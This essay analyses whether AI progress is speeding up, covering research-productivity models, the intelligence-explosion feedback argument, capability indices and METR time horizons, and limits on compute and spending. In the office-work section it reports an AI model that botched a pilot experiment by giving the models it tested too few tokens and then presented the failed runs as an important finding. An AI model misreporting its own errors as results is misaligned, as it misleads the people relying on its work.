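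If the pace of progress is proportional to *L*<sup>*y*</sup>, these answers imply that *y* is between 0.10 and 0.44. Ho and Whitfill's weight for staff, 0.33, is within this range and would make progress about 9 times as fast if *λ* is 1.

Most of the interviewees named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They expected AI labor to help more with small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. Some saw large gains from better experiment design, but others thought good researchers already choose their experiments well. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work, and the interviewers found all five people through their own contacts.

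### Gains that appear only at large scale

Results from small experiments often don't carry over to large models, which limits how much such experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may not improve GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how common this is. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed improvements from that period one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the ones they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. If their separate gains had multiplied, training would have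 become 21.7 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain below 100 times.

The team then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformers' loss fell faster as computation increased, so their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grew from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the typical computation of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to even an early form of the transformer.

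Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training data, also helps large runs more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the roughly 3,400-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

If this is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. Measured efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same rate.

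The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, while frontier models have many billions, so a small error in the exponent for LSTMs would change the extrapolation a lot. The study also leaves out reasoning models and doesn't test the effect of training data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes experiments with public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did.

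Some breakthroughs, like the transformer, bring benefits only at large scale. A researcher who tests such an idea on a small model may see little benefit and drop it. This is a particular problem for AI systems that do research with few chips, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses whether they could discover such breakthroughs.

### AI systems as researchers

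So far, research input has grown only because developers bought chips and hired people. If AI systems can do the research, better algorithms also increase research input. When *A* doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case *R* is proportional to *A*, and the model becomes

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. For a *λ* of 1, this gives:

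| *λ*/*β* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times |
| 1 | the same |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times |

If *λ*/*β* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take less than two and a half years. In practice, physical limits would eventually end the process. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call such an acceleration without more hardware a "software intelligence explosion". They found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which means that *λ*/*β* is above 1.

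Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 is just below that threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.2 instead of 1.1, the ratio would be 1.04. Existing data can't settle a question that depends on such a small difference.

The model also has flaws that better data wouldn't fix. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so in the model, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

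The model also includes the number of AI researchers but not how intelligent they are. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee. Their median guess was 6 times faster. If AI systems become better researchers as well as more numerous, this version of the model could understate the feedback.

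### The objection that experiments need chips

The main objection to the feedback argument is that AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If computing makes up two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, doubling *A* multiplies *R* by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or 1.26, instead of 2. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of *λ*/*β* by three, which puts all of them below 1. Their figure for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32. At that value, with a *λ* of 1, each doubling of *A* would take 1.6 times as long as the one before.

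The general conditions come from Whitfill and Wu, here in the notation used above:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* > *β* |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − *w*) × *λ* > *β* |
| Below 1 | *β* < 0 |

A negative *β* would mean that ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which is implausible. If *σ* is below 1, extra AI labor can speed up research for a while but can't keep accelerating it.

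Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow with *A*, and lasting acceleration again requires only that *λ* is larger than *β*, whatever the elasticity.

This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from such experiments. If they need tests close to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let them run more tests, because a test that uses 1% of a developer's chips still uses 1% after the algorithms improve.

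Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer such tests, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument about the world as a whole but a weaker one about a single developer. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about as fast as the largest training runs, so the number of large tests it can run has probably changed little. The findings on scale dependence also suggest that some large tests are hard to replace.

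Forethought has other reasons to expect a high elasticity. Companies can reorganize their work when one input becomes abundant, so long-run estimates of *σ* tend to be higher than short-run ones. Some methods, such as building better tools around an existing model, also need few large experiments. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

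Training time could also limit the feedback, since a new model can take months to train however many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could gradually shorten training, so the delay would slow the feedback but not necessarily stop it.

Cotra used the research model to estimate how much extra labor a given acceleration requires. Her example is Anthropic, whose models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, by the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress and growing computation for the rest, then doubling total progress through algorithms alone means they must improve faster by a factor of

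1 + 1 ÷ *s*

The factor is 3 at a share of one-half and 2.5 at two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its causes. If labor and computing have equal weight in research, labor has to rise by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on an increase of about 10 times.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If labor has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the required increase is the cube of the factor, or 8 to 27 times, even before adjusting for harder ideas. Whatever the weights, labor has to keep growing faster than it did before to maintain the faster pace, so a single rise in AI labor isn't enough.

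### What Patel and Erdil disagree about

Patel expects strong feedback because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, mainly through persistence and combining ideas from different fields. Critics point out that these systems have rarely produced important new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because developers mainly care whether a method works, and they can measure the result, for example by a model's loss on text outside its training data.

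One critic objects that most of the work is choosing good measures and creating the data to train for them. Patel answers that public training data has improved mainly through better filtering and AI-generated text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so AI systems doing research could probably do it too.

The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks. Patel's argument is therefore stronger on whether AI can do the research than on how much it would speed up progress.

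Erdil's doubts are mostly about the feedback. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems will, within three years, improve themselves by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He also thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for such confidence. But Patel, who moderated the debate, reports that both think even a 20% chance is reason enough to prepare.

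Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further modeling. For example, a developer could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. This would directly measure how much a shortage of chips slows research. Testing whether the improvements also work in the largest training runs would cost far more, and only a few companies could afford it.

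## Whether measured progress has sped up

If AI progress has sped up, a line charting what models can do over time should bend upward, provided the scale shows steady progress as a straight line. But AI ability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale can create or hide a bend.

Suppose a developer's models improve by the same amount every year, and each improvement quadruples the length of the tasks they can do. Scores on a fixed test follow an S-shaped curve, because they can't exceed 100%.

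| Year | Ability | Test score | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 16 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 64 hours |

A chart of test scores would show progress slowing, with yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. A chart of task length in hours would show it accelerating, with gains of 3, 12 and 48 hours. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, task length would form a straight line. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on what counts as steady progress.

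### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are useful for only a few years, because new models soon solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

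score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C*−*D*)</sup>)

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has. This lets the index compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the trend has changed. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and uses the 17 points at which the top score rose. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to these points, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint.

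| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit the scores at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two statistical tests that penalize the extra complexity. Both favored two lines, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the tests on 2,000 random resamples, two lines did better about 90% of the time on one test and 80% on the other. This is good evidence of a change, but the older scores are imprecise. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133, which is wider than the following year's entire gain.

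Progress could also speed up gradually, without a sharp bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to older results and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It did this for the ECI, the time horizon measured by the testing organization METR, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code.

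The first three measures had sped up. Two lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data are consistent with either a new steady pace or continuing acceleration.

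WeirdML showed no speed-up, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real one could easily go undetected. The three measures that did show a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of the index, ahead of two models with 166 points. GPT-5 held the record with 150 points in August 2025, so the record has since risen by at least 13 points a year. This is close to the rate since 2024, with no sign of a second change in pace.

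That comparison is accurate only to within a few points. Claude Fable 5.1 has 166 points in Mantell and Stewart's summary but 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee also found that a single score can hide large differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The S-shaped formula determines what counts as an equal step on the index, so a gain of 15 points at the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as 15 points at the top. The index will also rise faster than ability in general if developers put more effort into training models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

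### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which number more than a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form, the curve is

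probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. If *k* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is and is a poor guide to how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The contractors start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

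The data behind Epoch AI's slope test give both measures for several important models:

| Release | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 7 minutes |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |
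| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

The time horizon also bends upward on a logarithmic scale. In its test, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, much smaller than the one it found in the ECI. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

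The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on which model the calculation ends with. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes in November 2025, which means a doubling every 160 days. Ending instead with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days later and had a horizon of 289 minutes, shortens the doubling time to 121 days. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

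The ranges are so wide because METR has few tasks that are hard for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged this problem, though it also introduced a larger set of tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, it would pass 16 hours in June 2026.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, presented new evidence on public models. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, so this finding alone is not evidence of a further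 speed-up.

Critics have questioned the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

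If this objection is right, the speed-up is probably larger. The best models' time horizon rose from about 5 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, within the range that Fithian found easy. It then rose from 30 minutes to nearly 5 hours in the next 13 months.

Errors in human task times affect METR's time horizons more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth unchanged. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster.

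Both reanalyses use the tasks METR chose, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In its own studies, METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result.

### Mathematics and office work

The sharpest acceleration is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and equals a yearly rate of 64, 16 times the previous full-year record of four.

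Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, among the 372 problems on which an OpenAI model made progress in October.

The count is strong evidence that AI has become much more useful in mathematics, but it doesn't measure how fast AI improves. Even if AI improves steadily, the number of solved problems can jump when models reach the level that many problems require. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve and AI ability rises by one standard deviation a year. The number of problems AI can solve could then go from 2 to 16 to 50 in two years.

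The count also depends on how many problems developers try, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so a developer can afford thousands of attempts. Ten years ago, nobody could have hired mathematicians to work on 4,000 open problems at once.

The ECI shows no comparable leap. GPT-6 Astra's score in mathematics was four points above its overall score, equal to about three months of progress at the rate since 2024. But the index may no longer be able to show a leap in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space.

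Results from ordinary office work look very different. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and writing a short article. Its staff graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

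That doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses are often the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A human colleague would have had to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models three weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two are roughly level on the ECI, so the index does not capture some differences that matter in practice. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for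 their first attempt.

METR's update points to the same weakness. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI ability and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tests are too new to show whether judgment is improving faster than before. However, Epoch AI has already removed basic chart-making from its test and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. A model that scores 65% on a task saves less labor than one might expect from the score, because someone has to find and fix the errors, but a model that reaches 100% can take over the task completely.

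### What developers report about their own pace

Developers have data that outsiders lack, including results from unreleased models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

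In an interview the following month, covered by The News International, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, which he called a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. DeepMind also released several models between the two statements, and these may have benefited more from AI than earlier ones did. But the interview included no measurement comparable to the October index, so the October statement is better evidence about pace.

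METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled in a year, which is the main evidence for a recent speed-up at an AI developer. Newsroom America reports that METR named AI as a possible cause. The estimate is more credible than a company's own claim because METR is an outside organization, but it was published with heavy redactions, so other researchers can't check much of the reasoning.

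The choice of index may explain why Epoch AI's data show no such doubling. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch AI's index, the ECI, with Anthropic's own capability index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of the ECI. Todd would give Anthropic's index more weight because coding agents matter more for AI research than mathematics does.

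OpenAI mostly reports how much its researchers use AI, which doesn't show how much faster its models improve. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as the automated "AI Research Intern" he had wanted. An intern can save researchers a lot of time without changing the direction or pace of a whole laboratory. A remark made at a product launch also deserves less weight than a measurement.

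### Whether growing inputs explain the bend

If more chips or staff caused the speed-up, their growth should have increased before the models improved.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Computing capacity sold each quarter grows at about 6 times a year |
| 2024 | Growth in chip sales slows to about 2.5 times a year, while hyperscalers' capex starts to rise quickly |
| April 2024 | Best estimate for the bend in the ECI |
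| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data |
| October 2024 | Best estimate for the bend in METR's time horizon |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's research agents run for more hours than its researchers work |

The rise in capital spending came too late to explain any speed-up in spring 2024. Hyperscalers spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, and developers trained the models of spring 2024 on chips that were already installed. The surge in chip sales fits the timing better. H100s sold in 2023 took some months to install and models took some months more to train, so the effect of those sales would have appeared in 2024.

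Chip sales have grown more slowly since then, but the ECI has roughly kept its faster pace. Growth in the leading developers' own capacity may explain some of this. OpenAI's capacity grew 3.7 times in 2024 and 4.5 times in 2025, so its research didn't face the slowdown seen in worldwide chip sales.

For growing inputs to explain the whole bend, they would have had to grow much more slowly before it. In the research model, the long-run pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate of research input. If index points follow the same rule, a speed-up of 1.85 times requires a growth rate 1.85 times as high. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's research input grew 3.2 times a year. Before the bend it would have had to grow only

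3.2<sup>1/1.85</sup> = 1.9 times a year

OpenAI's staff doubled during 2023, and its computing capacity was probably growing even faster. The model also predicts that progress responds over several years to faster input growth, but both measures changed within months.

Reasoning models better explain the speed of the change. Developers could now turn computation into ability in two new ways, by training models with reinforcement learning and by letting them think for longer. The ECI rose 7 points in the three months between o1-preview and o1, nearly as much as in a typical year before its growth sped up.

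The dates seem to contradict this explanation, because o1-preview appeared five months after the estimated bend and even after the end of its 90% interval. The cause may be Epoch AI's method, which requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, the steeper line would start above the old one, and the two would meet at an earlier date. At the estimated slopes, a jump of this size is enough to move the meeting point from September back to April:

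(15.5 − 8.3) points a year × 0.43 years = 3.1 points

In Epoch AI's data, o1-preview scored 2.9 points above the best earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

But some of the improvement came before reasoning models. The record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by 5 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May. METR's time horizon nearly tripled between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The models' scores are uncertain by several points, but the timing fits the arrival of large numbers of H100s. Most likely, more chips ended a slow year after GPT-4, and reasoning models then added a larger and faster gain.

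Some of that gain came from a one-time jump in late 2024. From o1 in December 2024 to the record in October 2026, the ECI rose by about 13 points a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 15.5, which includes the jump, but still over 50% faster than the 8.3 points a year before the bend.

### Whether the faster pace can last without AI researchers

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the speed-up may be temporary because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training computation, a tenfold increase in it adds only 9% to the total. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once it reaches that share, it can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.

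Developers may have used up much of this easy growth by mid-2025. In its notes on training, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as the first stage of training for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. The ECI's rise has not clearly slowed since then, which is some evidence against Popst's view. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that much larger reinforcement learning runs could have produced an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. The new method therefore seems to have brought steady rather than explosive gains.

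AI systems that do research can't explain the 2024 speed-up because, as Popst points out, it came at least 18 months before coding models began to help researchers much. Such systems could explain a speed-up in 2026, such as the one METR estimated at Anthropic, but the ECI and DeepMind's internal index both show a steady pace up to October.

Developers could help separate these explanations by publishing how much computation each new model used for reinforcement learning and how much for the first stage of training. If progress slowed when the share of reinforcement learning stopped rising, that would support Popst. Quarterly figures for research computing and research staff would show whether progress follows those inputs after a delay.

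Developers could measure the contribution of AI researchers by recording who proposed each change that ends up in a finished model, who designed the experiment behind it and how much training computation it saved. DeepMind's figure of 88% is a start, but a code change can be anything from a corrected typo to a new training method. Developers could also give agents to some randomly chosen research teams before others, similar to the experiment Ho and Whitfill suggest for computing budgets.

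Outside testers could help by giving every new generation of models the same open-ended research tasks and grading the results by the same standard. If models became able to choose good experiments and notice their own mistakes, and progress then sped up while chips and staff kept growing at their old rates, the most likely cause would be research done by the models.

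## How long the inputs can keep growing

The five leading developers had about four times as much computing capacity at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, while the world's total tripled. Developers can't use more chips than exist, so their capacity can't keep growing faster than the world's total forever.

### A larger share of the world's chips

Josh You of Epoch AI points out that developers can increase their computing capacity faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, and models for images, biology or robotics.

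If a group's capacity grows by a factor *d* each year and the world's by a factor *w*, a share *s* reaches 100% after

ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(*d* ÷ *w*) years

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% within five and reaches 100% after 5.6. The five leading developers started with about 38%, so together they would run out of room sooner. The table shows how much depends on the world's growth:

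| World's growth per year | OpenAI and Anthropic, from 20% | Five developers, from 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 8.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.5 times | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |

If growth in the stock of chips settles at 2.5 times, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the five developers will reach the limit in early 2028. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because other customers hold long contracts for much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta won't switch off the systems that choose their advertisements. A developer can take over another user's chips, as Anthropic did in its deal for Colossus, but at a high price.

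AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made a similar argument in 2025. It projected that the leading company's computing capacity would grow 40-fold by December 2027, with the world's stock growing about 10-fold and the company's share of it 4-fold. That meant the stock would grow 2.25 times a year and the share 1.5 times. In 2025 OpenAI's share did grow about 1.5 times, but the world's stock grew faster than forecast.

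OpenAI's plans already imply a slight slowdown. It expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW, compared with about threefold a year before. With computation per watt improving 1.4-fold a year, its computing capacity would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

### What fourfold growth would cost

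Once developers can't increase their share any further, their capacity can quadruple each year only if the world's does. Chip sales would then have to quadruple too. With the usual 30% yearly gain in computation per dollar, spending would have to grow by

4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 times a year

Even if the unusual 55% improvement of 2025 were repeated every year, capital spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 each year. Epoch AI says only that it would have to more than double annually.

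Hyperscalers' capex has grown about 70% a year, which buys 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much computing capacity each year. On that trend it will exceed $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mantell and Stewart. From there, the two paths separate quickly:

| Year | Capex growing 70% a year | Capex needed for fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
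| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $29 trillion |

One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and 3% of US GDP. The last figure in the table is close to the size of today's US economy. Even the 70% path would take more than 4% of current world output by 2030, and hyperscalers already spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

Computing capacity would keep growing even if spending levelled off. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled in a year and capex then stays flat. Because chips keep improving, each year's purchases would add 30% more capacity than the last year's. Ignoring retired chips, the stock would still grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

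### Whether revenue can pay for it

Developers' revenue has grown about fast enough to support fourfold growth in capacity. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the total is somewhat inflated.

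If this revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach an annual rate of about $945 billion in August 2028 and $2.8 trillion in August 2029. That is less than a third of the capex in the right-hand column of the table. Chips last several years, so revenue doesn't have to cover their whole price at once, but investors would have to lend the difference on an unprecedented scale.

You and Bye consider two explanations for the recent surge. Coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to win customers very quickly, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year and threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in AI may open a new market before the last one is full, which would keep revenue growing fast for longer.

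Revenue growth shows some signs of slowing. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, far less than in the second, though four quarters at that rate would still multiply it by 4.6.

If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't treat this as a forecast. Either revenue growth slows before then, or AI changes the economy enough to make that much revenue possible. A faster-growing economy could also afford more chips, which would raise the limit on capex. But companies have to pay for chips before the models that run on them earn anything. To keep developers on the fourfold path, models that exist by about 2028 would need to raise economic growth sharply by then.

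### Chip factories, packaging and memory

Manufacturing capacity also limits how many AI chips companies can buy, however much they spend. An AI chip combines processor dies from an advanced production line with stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced dies, and joins dies and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS.

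Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced dies. Most of the other advanced dies went into phones and ordinary computers. AI chip designers could therefore get more dies by outbidding other customers, but more packaging and HBM had to come from new production capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.9 times in 2025, when it reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that hold the dies).

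These percentages depend on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and on assumptions about how many working chips each wafer yields. But any errors in those estimates or assumptions are far too small to explain the difference between 90% and 12%.

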